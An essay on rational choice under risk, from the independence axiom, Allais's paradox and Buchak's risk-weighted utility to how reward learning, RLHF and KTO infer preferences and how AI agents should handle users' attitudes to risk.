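*On The Independence Axiom* replies that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events from the beginning, so that she neither changes her mind at the second stage nor acts against her preferences. Its example is an investor who always maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. A commenter objected that someone with a logarithmic utility function would make the same investments while obeying independence. According to the reply, this is true when gains compound but not when they add up. Even if that is right, the investor's rule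 does not explain why anyone should want the sure 3,000 in one choice and the 4,000 in the other.

### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina made a fuller case for such preferences in 1989. He argued that the exploitation argument rests on the false assumption that a person must ignore risks she has already run. In one of his examples, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give it outright to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin demands another, because his mother said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She can reasonably answer that he has already had his chance.

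In the same way, the woman who survives the first stage can take into account the 75% risk of getting nothing she has just faced. She still sees her options as a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, so she still wants the 4,000. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she needs no willpower, because she now prefers to keep the gamble.

But this means that two people with the same options may have to choose differently. A stranger offered a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000 should take the 3,000, while the woman should gamble because of an earlier draw that is already over. It is also unclear how far back she should go in counting earlier risks. Everyone has survived some, and if all of them count, she may never face a sure thing. If only some count, she needs a rule for deciding which.

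The mother's case is easier to accept because fairness explains why the past matters, whereas money won in a lottery raises no question of fairness. Benjamin had an equal chance of the treat, and a second toss would give Abigail less than an equal chance.

### Buchak's risk function

Machina and McClennen try to show that a person can violate independence without being exploited, but she also needs a reason to violate it. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that someone with a large safety net can take more risk, so the outcome that two gambles share should affect the choice between them. A commenter noticed that people do the opposite in Allais's choices, playing safe when the shared outcome is $1 million and taking the risk when it is nothing.

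Allais, who according to Mongin was concerned with "the rational man", appealed to the value of security. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, builds a similar idea into a general theory. She begins with two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with a curved utility function, although only Alice values money that way.

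Buchak adds a risk function, r, which describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. If a lottery gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If Bob's utility equals the number of dollars and his risk function is r(p) = p², an even chance of $100 is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to him. He therefore prefers a sure $50.

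For lotteries with more outcomes, start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose that a lottery pays $1 with a 50% chance, $2 with a 25% chance and $4 with a 25% chance. Bob is sure of $1, has a 50% chance of at least $1 more, and has a 25% chance of another $2 on top of that. The lottery is worth

1 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 2 = 1.375

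to him, compared with an expected value of 2. With p² as the risk function, there is a simple way to picture this number. It is what he would get on average if he drew from the lottery twice and had to keep the worse result.

The formula has the same structure as Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, which Tversky and Kahneman used in the 1992 version of prospect theory. Like that version, it never ranks a stochastically dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, provided that r always rises. Buchak also covers choices where people have to rely on their own degrees of belief, while Quiggin took the probabilities as given. She claims that a rational person may choose this way, whereas Tversky and Kahneman wanted to describe people's choices.

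### Allais's choices with the risk function p²

Give nothing, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p²:

| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

She takes Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Allais expected. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take Gambles 2 and 4. They differ on the first choice because she gives extra weight to the last percentage point before certainty. Raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by raising it from 10% to 11%.

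The same risk function does not produce the common ratio effect. An 80% chance gets 64% of the weight of certainty, and a 20% chance also gets 64% of the weight of a 25% chance, so this person would choose the same prize in both questions. The effect does appear with other risk functions, such as r(p) = (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1). If utility equals money, the sure 3,000 then beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 3,000 to 2,853, but the 20% chance of 4,000 beats the 25% chance of 3,000 by 515 to 496.

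### Is a taste for security part of rationality?

Buchak starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. A person's utilities represent how much she wants each outcome, and her probabilities represent how likely she thinks each option is to bring it about. According to Buchak, these judgements do not settle what the person should do, because she also has to decide how far to give up a guarantee of something fairly good for a chance of something better.

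Two people may want money equally and agree on all the probabilities, yet one may think the best way to pursue it is to secure a minimum, while the other prefers to keep the chance of a large win. Expected utility theory requires both to choose by average utility. Buchak asks why rational people must do this when they are free to choose their ends.

An expected utility theorist can answer that the exploitation argument is the reason. Buchak's chooser violates independence, so she has to rely on one of the defences above, with its drawbacks. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What is risk aversion?*, make a different objection. They doubt that attitudes to risk are separate from desires. Someone who dislikes running a 10% risk of losing 18 years of life may have a desire about that risk as well as desires about how long she lives. If so, we can include that desire in her utilities and don't need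 a risk function.

### One bet or a hundred

Johanna Thoma argued in 2019 that Buchak's theory runs into trouble when people face many risky choices over a lifetime. Suppose that someone with the risk function p² can accept an even chance of gaining 2.5 units of utility or losing 1. The bet is worth

−1 + 0.5² × 3.5 = −0.125

to her, so she refuses it. But 100 independent bets of this kind, taken together, are worth about 65 to her. They gain 75 on average, and the wins and losses mostly balance out, so even the worse of two attempts would usually bring a large gain. If she considers the bets one at a time, she turns down a package that she would love to have.

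She could instead judge each bet as part of the whole series. Thoma thinks common assumptions about rational planning require this, but then the recommendations of Buchak's theory are nearly the same as those of expected utility theory. This is a serious problem for Buchak's account of everyday caution, because people face small risks all the time. It is less of a problem for her account of Allais's choices, because few people are offered $1 million more than once, and no later series of bets would make up for losing it.

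In 2017, Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem for the million-dollar choices. Someone who wins $1 million might then fall ill, marry happily or lose the money, so winning is not really a final outcome. A sure $1 million is a lottery over the ways the winner's life could go, and in this sense Gamble 1 does not offer certainty.

Suppose that the rest of the woman's life in the earlier example adds a random amount to the utility of every prize, following a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.887 to her and Gamble 2 0.900. She now takes Gamble 2, and she still takes Gamble 4, so Allais's pattern disappears. The pattern would survive somewhat more uncertainty if $5 million were worth less to her, since Gamble 1 was originally worth only 0.01 more than Gamble 2. But a theory that applies to whole lives can't just assume that any prize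 is certain.

In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak responded to this criticism and to one by James Joyce about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. In a footnote to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma still questions whether the theory can accommodate Allais's pattern.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Expected utility theorists can also accept the choices and keep the axiom if they count disappointment as part of the outcome when someone turns down a sure fortune and wins nothing in Gamble 2. Thornley defends Allais's pattern this way in his comment on the 2026 essay.

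The disappointment may have to be very large. If her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, Gamble 2 is worth 1.09 minus 1% of the disappointment. She will prefer Gamble 1 only if the disappointment is greater than 9, or nine times the value of winning $1 million. But if $5 million is worth only 1.2 to her, a disappointment greater than 1 is enough.

Redescription also blocks the original exploitation argument if the woman would feel the same way about the smaller prizes. Before the draw, she thinks of the gamble as one more way to win nothing in a game she will probably lose anyway. If she reaches the second stage, losing would mean she had given up a sure 3,000. If she takes this disappointment into account when she first compares the options, she may not want the first swap.

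As Savage saw, a theorist can make any choice consistent in this way. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that independence then becomes unfalsifiable and gives no grounds for calling a choice irrational. The axiom constrains choices only if outcomes are things like sums of money or years of life, and Allais's pattern then violates it.

Gustafsson accepts that redescription needs a limit. He treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them, and as different otherwise. Disappointment can make outcomes different, because anyone may reasonably want to avoid feeling bad. In his view, having been money-pumped cannot, because the lost money is a sunk cost and the person has no reason to care how they lost it. This restores the axiom's force, but we now need a view about which preferences are reasonable before we can apply it, and expected utility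 theory was supposed to work without such a view.

One commenter on the essay suggested testing whether disappointment causes the pattern by giving the prizes to a good cause and never telling the chooser what happened. The chooser would then have nothing to feel disappointed about, so if people still chose Gambles 1 and 4, disappointment could not be the reason. One reader replied that they would still choose both if the money went to a charity, but would take more risk if the charity were already well funded. This is only an anecdote, but anyone who keeps to the pattern under these conditions cannot justify it by their feelings and has to defend security as worth wanting for its own sake.

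## Learning what people want from choices that break expected utility

Some people who take a sure sum want the security, and others would call their choice a mistake if someone explained the conflict with expected utility to them. Engineers face this problem in reward learning, where a machine infers what a person wants from her choices. The system records her choices or ratings, assumes a rule by which values produce choices, and finds the values that make the recorded choices most likely. An artificial agent can then use these values to act for her in situations where nobody has seen her choose.

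Much of this work is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, with the reward being a number its designers assign to each result. In the inverse problem, researchers infer the rewards from someone's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two uses that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell saw for this in 2000. The inferred rewards could help to model how people and animals learn, and designers could give them to a machine. For example, a car that has learned how a driver trades speed against safety can plan a route on a new road, which it couldn't do if it had only learned to copy the driver's turns.

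Companies that train language models also learn rewards by asking people which of two answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

People slip, so most systems use the logistic rule for choice noise from economics, with a parameter β added:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))).

V is the value of an option to the person, and β is a noise parameter that sets how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the better one. *RLHS* (2025), a paper about feedback from people who can't foresee the effects of what they are rating, credits the rule to Luce (1959).

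### One person, two inferred utilities

In 1979, 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. Only 35% took a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000. Suppose a system treats these answers as the repeated choices of one noisy person, and assumes that winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning 4,000 has a utility of 1, and β is 10. The only unknown is u, the utility of 3,000.

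In the first question, the sure sum is worth u and the gamble 0.80. For the rule to give 80% safe choices,

10(u − 0.80) = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39, so u ≈ 0.94.

In the second question, the options are worth 0.25u and 0.20. For the rule to give 35% safe choices,

10(0.25u − 0.20) = ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62, so u ≈ 0.55.

Suppose the person now asks whether to take a sure 3,000 or a 70% chance of 4,000. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.70. A system that learned from her answer to the first question would recommend the sure 3,000, while one that learned from her answer to the second would recommend the gamble. Their recommendations would differ for any chance of 4,000 between 55% and 94%.

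Training one system on both questions doesn't solve the problem. With equal weight on each, the best fit is u ≈ 0.91, which implies 75% safe choices in the first question and 57% in the second, where the real figure is only 35%. Whatever the value of β, the first question gives a utility above 0.80 and the second a utility below it, because this kind of noise never makes the option with lower expected utility the majority choice.

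The example also treats many people as if they were one person, as RLHF often does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when people have different utilities, a system that pools their comparisons can choose an option that gives them much less utility on average than another would. In the worst cases, the loss grows exponentially with β.

### How much harm a wrong rule does

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a system using the noisy rule can have the wrong β and still rank courses of action correctly, because the wrong β only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same trade-off between the scale of the rewards and the scale of the noise. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse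 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that a system that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error in its rule.

The certainty effect is a different sort of error, since no β can produce it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such errors affect the inferred rewards. It first shows that, for any set of recorded actions, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes, but whose rewards the system gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the recorded actions.

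Their second answer is more hopeful, but it requires choice probabilities to respond smoothly to rewards, in a sense they call strong log-concavity. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never turn her towards vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred rewards is then at most 2/c times the average gap between her real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. In simulations, and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the assumed choice rule led to small errors in the rewards. This is reassuring when the rule is nearly right, but in the second 1979 question it is off by 22 percentage points.

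*Human irrationality* (2021) found that biased behaviour sometimes helped a system to infer rewards, provided that the system knew which bias the simulated person had. Assuming the noisy rule with β = 10 harmed the system's inferences much more than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off. A system that assumes the noisy rule would infer that she values the small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

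Systems can also misjudge which options a person has. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that overlooks this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In extreme cases, such errors lead the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the noisy rule but gives each response its own β, so that some answers count for less than others. Earlier methods lowered β for every response to a question that seemed difficult, which also discounted the people who had avoided the bias.

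Someone still has to decide which answers are biased. If the system lowers β to 1 for the first 1979 question and keeps it at 10 for the second, the best joint fit is u ≈ 0.76, and the system would advise gambling on an 80% chance of 4,000. If it does the reverse, the best joint fit is u ≈ 0.94, and the system would advise against that gamble.

### Learning the attitude to risk

Another remedy is to learn both what people value and how they respond to risk. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people maximise average reward, but several researchers had dropped this assumption by 2017. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used value functions shaped like those of prospect theory and estimated them from simulated behaviour, including that of a ride-sharing passenger.

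Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, used models called coherent risk measures, in which a person considers a set of possible probabilities for the outcomes and judges each option by the least favourable probabilities in the set. If the set contains only the true probabilities, she ignores risk, and if it contains every possibility, she plans for the worst case. The models described ten people in a simulated driving game better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a crash was possible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sped up the learning by putting the driver in situations that revealed the most about her tolerance for risk.

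This class can represent the certainty effect because it includes Buchak's formula with utility equal to money and the risk function (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1), which produced the common ratio effect in the previous section. But a good fit to ten people's driving is not evidence that the models would predict choices between sure and uncertain sums.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use a reward function to describe the task and a separate utility function to describe the person's attitude to risk over her total reward. Her behaviour can then depend on what she has already earned. For example, she might choose a sure €50 over a gamble on €150 when she has nothing, but take the gamble when she already has €1,000.

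Lazzati and Metelli prove that a person's behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions, some of which wrongly predict her behaviour in other environments. Observing her in several environments rules out some of these functions. But Lazzati and Metelli's model assumes that she maximises expected utility, so if she shows the certainty effect, no utility function would fit all her choices.

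Putting decision weights into the rule works better. If we replace the probabilities in the example with the weights from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula and keep β at 10, the two questions nearly agree:

| Assumed rule | u from the first question | u from the second | u from both | Safe choices implied by the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with noise | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 75% and 57% |
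| Decision weights with noise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 79% and 39% |

The actual shares were 80% and 35%. The improvement is not very surprising, because Kahneman and Tversky devised decision weights to explain answers like these.

### The same behaviour with different values

Even with the better rule, we don't know why the person weights probabilities as she does. She may misjudge them, so that an 80% chance feels like 61%, or she may understand them perfectly and choose these weights because she cares about security, like Buchak's chooser. Both descriptions use the same formula and predict the same choices between lotteries, so observing more of her choices can't distinguish them. But she would welcome a correction only if she were misjudging the probabilities.

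Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function, which contains what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes her skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always imagine a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are.

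Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the rewards. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| What she wants | How she acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same way whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
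| To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not claim to prove, that a realistic explanation must be longer because it also has to specify the form and strength of every bias. They do show that reversing both the rewards and the planner in a realistic explanation gives another that is about as simple. For Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, the reversed explanation would be that they wanted to avoid money but were bad at doing so.

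These results hold only for programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. The results also don't show that reward learning fails in practice. People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about wants and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone.

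In their example, Alice has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite motives. Knowing how she reached her decision could tell us which motive she had, but only if we could tell what each step in her thinking meant.

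Engineers can supply the missing assumptions in several ways, usually by fixing the choice rule in advance, as the systems in the 1979 example did. Even then, identifying the rewards exactly requires a further assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a result by van der Laan and colleagues, who assume a known way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

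*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns the choice rule from cases where the rewards are known, then applies it to cases where they aren't. This could reveal a bias that nobody had thought to model. But the method still requires someone to know the rewards in some cases, and it assumes that people turn wants into actions the same way in the others.

A system could also ask people which of their choices they regard as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is enough, citing the disagreements and changes of mind in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study. The later experiments on revised choices strengthen this doubt.

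*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes a prescriptive approach, proposing interfaces that lead people to choose by the rule the system assumes, without changing what they want. For lotteries, this might mean multiplying out the chances for them, or showing two versions of a question side by side, as Benjamin and colleagues did. The inferred values would be more consistent. But if someone really values security, an interface that leads her to give up the sure sum would cause the system to infer her values incorrectly.

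### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, now a popular method for training language models. Instead of learning from pairs of answers, it needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. Given its name, we might expect the method to model the certainty effect.

In this method, an answer's reward r is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began. A reference point z₀ represents the average reward across the answers the model could give. The value of a desirable answer is then

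λ / (1 + e^(−β(r − z₀))),

where λ sets how much such answers count and β how sharply the curve bends. For an undesirable answer, r and z₀ change places, and λ can be different. Training raises these values, so the model becomes more likely to give good answers and less likely to give bad ones.

The reference point and the curve, which flattens in both directions, come from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's power function with the logistic function because the power function made training unstable. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, but the method makes loss aversion optional and by default weights good and bad answers equally. Once the numbers of good and bad examples are balanced, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers up to one and a half times the weight of bad ones.

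They left out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full range of answers a model might give and the probability of each. Without weighting, prospect theory doesn't predict the certainty effect, because Tversky and Kahneman's value function alone favours the riskier option in both 1979 questions. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which adapts this kind of training to control tasks, also omits weighting and lists a reference point, diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion as the key principles of prospect theory.

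The method matched or beat the leading method based on pairs for models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it raised the score on a test of mathematical reasoning from 40.0% to 53.5%. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered that score to 42.0%. These results show that the curve is useful in training, but not that people value answers in this way.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores probability weighting. Following the 1992 formula, it assumes that people overestimate the chance of a model's extreme answers and underestimate the chance of typical ones. During training, the method ignores parts of an answer whose probability has shifted too far. Models trained this way on a fixed set of suitable answers did as well as models trained on newly generated answers, which take longer to produce.

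Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money because measuring it across so many possible answers is impractical. Their method also helped with mathematics problems, where they concede that human utility seems irrelevant, so the benefit may come from steadier training rather than from a match with human perception. The weights apply to the probabilities of a model's answers and are not used to infer whether someone wants a sure 3,000.

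### Models trained on thousands of gambles

Psychologists have instead tried to predict choices between lotteries as accurately as they can. In *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) presented over 240,000 human judgements on more than 13,000 problems. This dataset was the first version of choices13k, in which Lim and Strzalecki found no violations of expected utility. According to *SimBench* (2025), the participants were 14,711 American online workers, who chose between two gambling machines and received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus.

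Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 problems to compare theories. Instead of choosing a formula for the utility function or the decision weights, they let a neural network find the best curve that each theory allowed. They then tested the results on problems that the network had not seen:

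| Theory | What the network could learn | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A utility function and decision weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, and when to use which | 84.15% |
| No theory | Any pattern involving both gambles | 84.81% |

Decision weights added less than one percentage point. This small gain may be due more to the problems than to how people choose. A computer generated the problems, and such problems rarely form pairs like Allais's, so a model can predict the choices in most of them and still miss the certainty effect. Peterson and colleagues also found much less overweighting of unlikely outcomes than earlier studies did, and attributed this partly to their wider range of problems.

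The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Regret theory is based on this idea, but several established theories that compare the options did no better than prospect theory. The mixture model succeeded by switching between familiar parts. One of its weighting curves is a straight line, as in expected utility, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. The model switches between them mainly according to the worst outcome and the number of possible losses.

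Of these models, the unrestricted network is the most accurate but the least helpful for reward learning. It takes in two gambles and returns the probability that people choose the first. It doesn't assign a value to either gamble, so an agent could use it to imitate people but would have nothing to maximise on their behalf.

Later work has moved to language models, which can also handle problems without stated numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) used 1,000 problems described in words, keeping 100 of them for testing. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a model on choices13k to give reasons along with its predictions. The reasons included variety seeking, framing and the underweighting of small probabilities, the last of which is the opposite of what prospect theory assumes. A model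 can give a plausible reason for a choice that is not why the person made it.

### Whether to serve the effect or correct it

Peterson and colleagues called their theory descriptive and left turning it into a normative one to future work. The same gap exists in RLHF. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do changed which of its actions they preferred. The paper therefore distinguishes the beliefs people have when they give feedback from the beliefs they ought to have.

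In the 1979 example, the system with decision weights inferred a utility of 0.74 for 3,000. Suppose an agent uses this system to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. If it keeps the weights, the gamble is worth 0.61 and the agent takes the sure sum, as 80% of the people it learned from did. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) develops a planning method for agents that keep such weights. If the agent instead treats the weights as a mistake and uses the real probability, the gamble is worth 0.80 and the agent takes it. Both agents use the same model, which predicts people's choices equally well in either case.

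An engineer who decides to correct the effect also has to choose which of a person's two answers to change. An agent that corrected everyone the way Savage corrected himself would take the option paying 3,000 in both questions, while one that dropped the decision weights would take the chance at 4,000 in both.

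## Artificial agents that take risks for someone else

Suppose a woman lets an AI agent invest part of her savings. The agent finds a trade that is equally likely to gain $1,000 or lose $750. The trade gains $125 on average, but she would turn it down. Someone has to decide whether the agent should be as cautious as she is.

The agent's designers may have decided this without noticing. Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that designers usually express what they want from an agent as a score, then program or train it to maximise the expected score. If every dollar adds the same amount to the score, the agent makes the trade. Designers can make it more cautious by having each extra dollar add less to the score as her wealth grows. But the agent would still maximise an expected score, so it could not reproduce her choices if she shows the certainty effect.

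### One trade or a hundred

The woman might feel differently about 100 such trades, provided that they are independent. She would then lose money overall only if she won 42 or fewer of them:

| | One trade | 100 independent trades |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | $125 | $12,500 |
| Chance of an overall loss | 50% | 6.7% |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Value with the risk function p² | −$312.50 | about $7,600 |

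Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) use this bet in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, but mistakenly put the average gain at $250 a play. They expect many people to refuse it once but to be more willing to play it 100 times. The last row of the table shows that Buchak's formula gives the same verdicts if utility equals money, as it did in Thoma's earlier example of 100 bets.

These attitudes are hard to fit into expected utility theory, as Paul Samuelson showed in 1963. Suppose the woman would refuse the trade however much money she had. After 99 of 100 trades, she would rather skip the last one whatever the results so far, so she must prefer 99 trades to 100. By the same reasoning she prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. An expected utility maximiser who always refuses a single trade must therefore refuse the whole series.

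This argument doesn't apply to her if she refuses the trade only while she is poor, because she might become rich enough partway through to want the rest. Few people with savings to invest are in that position. With a logarithmic utility function, for example, she would refuse a single trade only if she had less than $3,000 in total.

The theory rules out the combination but doesn't determine which attitude she should change. She could become bolder about single trades or more cautious about the series, just as Savage could have made his answers consistent by changing either one.

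If the agent will make hundreds of small trades for her, there is a good case for judging them as a series, because she keeps all the gains, bears all the losses, and would probably accept the whole series if offered it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that automation could make even cautious people behave more like expected utility maximisers, because agents can make many more decisions than people can.

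But investments often lose money at the same time. If the trades had a correlation of just 0.1, the chance of an overall loss would rise from 6.7% to about a third. If all 100 depended on a single market movement, she would have a 50% chance of losing $75,000. She could also run out of money early. If she has only $3,000 to invest, there is a one in 16 chance that she loses it all in the first four trades.

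### The user's choice or the designer's

A designer faces a series of choices even if each user makes only one, because the same program runs for everyone. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an agent acts for. The agent could stand in for its user, for whoever used to make the decision, or for a designer or regulator who determines how thousands of agents behave.

In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but she thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first. Now suppose a designer is programming the centre's response to 100 independent emergencies like this. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people. This caution looks unreasonable, because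 always taking the risky option saves 150 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

The coordinator and the designer face different decisions, so both can be consistent, but the program can follow only one of them. Thoma notes that MIT's Moral Machine website, which asked people worldwide how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, presented each crash as a single choice. The project assumed that the individual's perspective was the right one.

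Adopting that perspective can lead to more deaths. Suppose a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Thoma expects many people to stay in the lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

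But a designer who makes every agent neutral about risk takes over a decision that we normally leave to individuals. Thoma distinguishes this from traffic rules, which everyone accepts because they benefit when others follow them. A cautious user gets no such benefit here, since her agent faces the same risks as before and takes more of them. Responsibility also becomes harder to share. Users can say that they would never have taken the gamble, and designers who copy their users' attitudes to risk can say that they never wanted the extra deaths. Thoma does not think either the designer's or the user's perspective is right in every context.

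The designer's case is stronger for rescues than for investments. Someone who doesn't know which of the four accident victims she will be has a 25% chance of survival under the safe policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one, so the risky policy is better for her however cautious she is. But if 100 users each make the $1,000 trade once, about 50 of them lose $750 and receive none of the others' gains. The designer can expect the users to gain overall, but each cautious user has taken a risk she did not want.

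### A copy of the user or a ready-made tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues, who wrote their report for the research group Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, describe two models for such agents. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developers chose, and users pick from a menu after seeing how each version performs. Retirement funds already work like this. The broker Charles Schwab published these hypothetical results for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014:

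| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

The developers of a travel agent could likewise publish how often each version's users missed flights, how long they waited in airports and what they paid for tickets.

The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. If her caution was only a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about not running such risks, the adviser has harmed her, even though she is richer. Copying her attitude to risk is more attractive in the second case. Copying also suits an agent that writes emails or arranges meetings in someone's name, because other people will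 treat the agent's decisions as that person's own.

However, an agent that copies a reckless user's attitude to risk may harm other people. Copying a cautious user can also be dangerous. If she hates being late, her self-driving car might calculate that it should drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Developers can limit what an agent may copy, or start with a standard attitude and adjust it slightly for each user. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour ready-made tools, partly because of these dangers and partly because they doubt that developers can measure a person's attitude accurately enough to copy it.

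### Asking people about risk

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, people's general statements about risk and their records of past behaviour are better evidence of their attitudes than choices among lotteries. They would have an artificial agent start by asking a user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. An artificial travel agent might then get her to the airport six hours before an international flight if she answered 0 or 1, three hours if she answered 4 to 6, and one hour if she answered 9 or 10. It could then adjust as it learned from her choices.

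There are good reasons to distrust hypothetical lotteries. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose in ten steps. People chose more cautiously when they played for real money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only if the money was real. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that different methods identified different people as the most risk-averse.

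The main evidence for self-reports comes from Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, who surveyed 22,000 Germans. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, a simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable measure, and self-reports predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. But experiments can confirm self-reports only if they are reasonable evidence themselves. The survey therefore supports asking people directly, but it does not justify dismissing lotteries in general.

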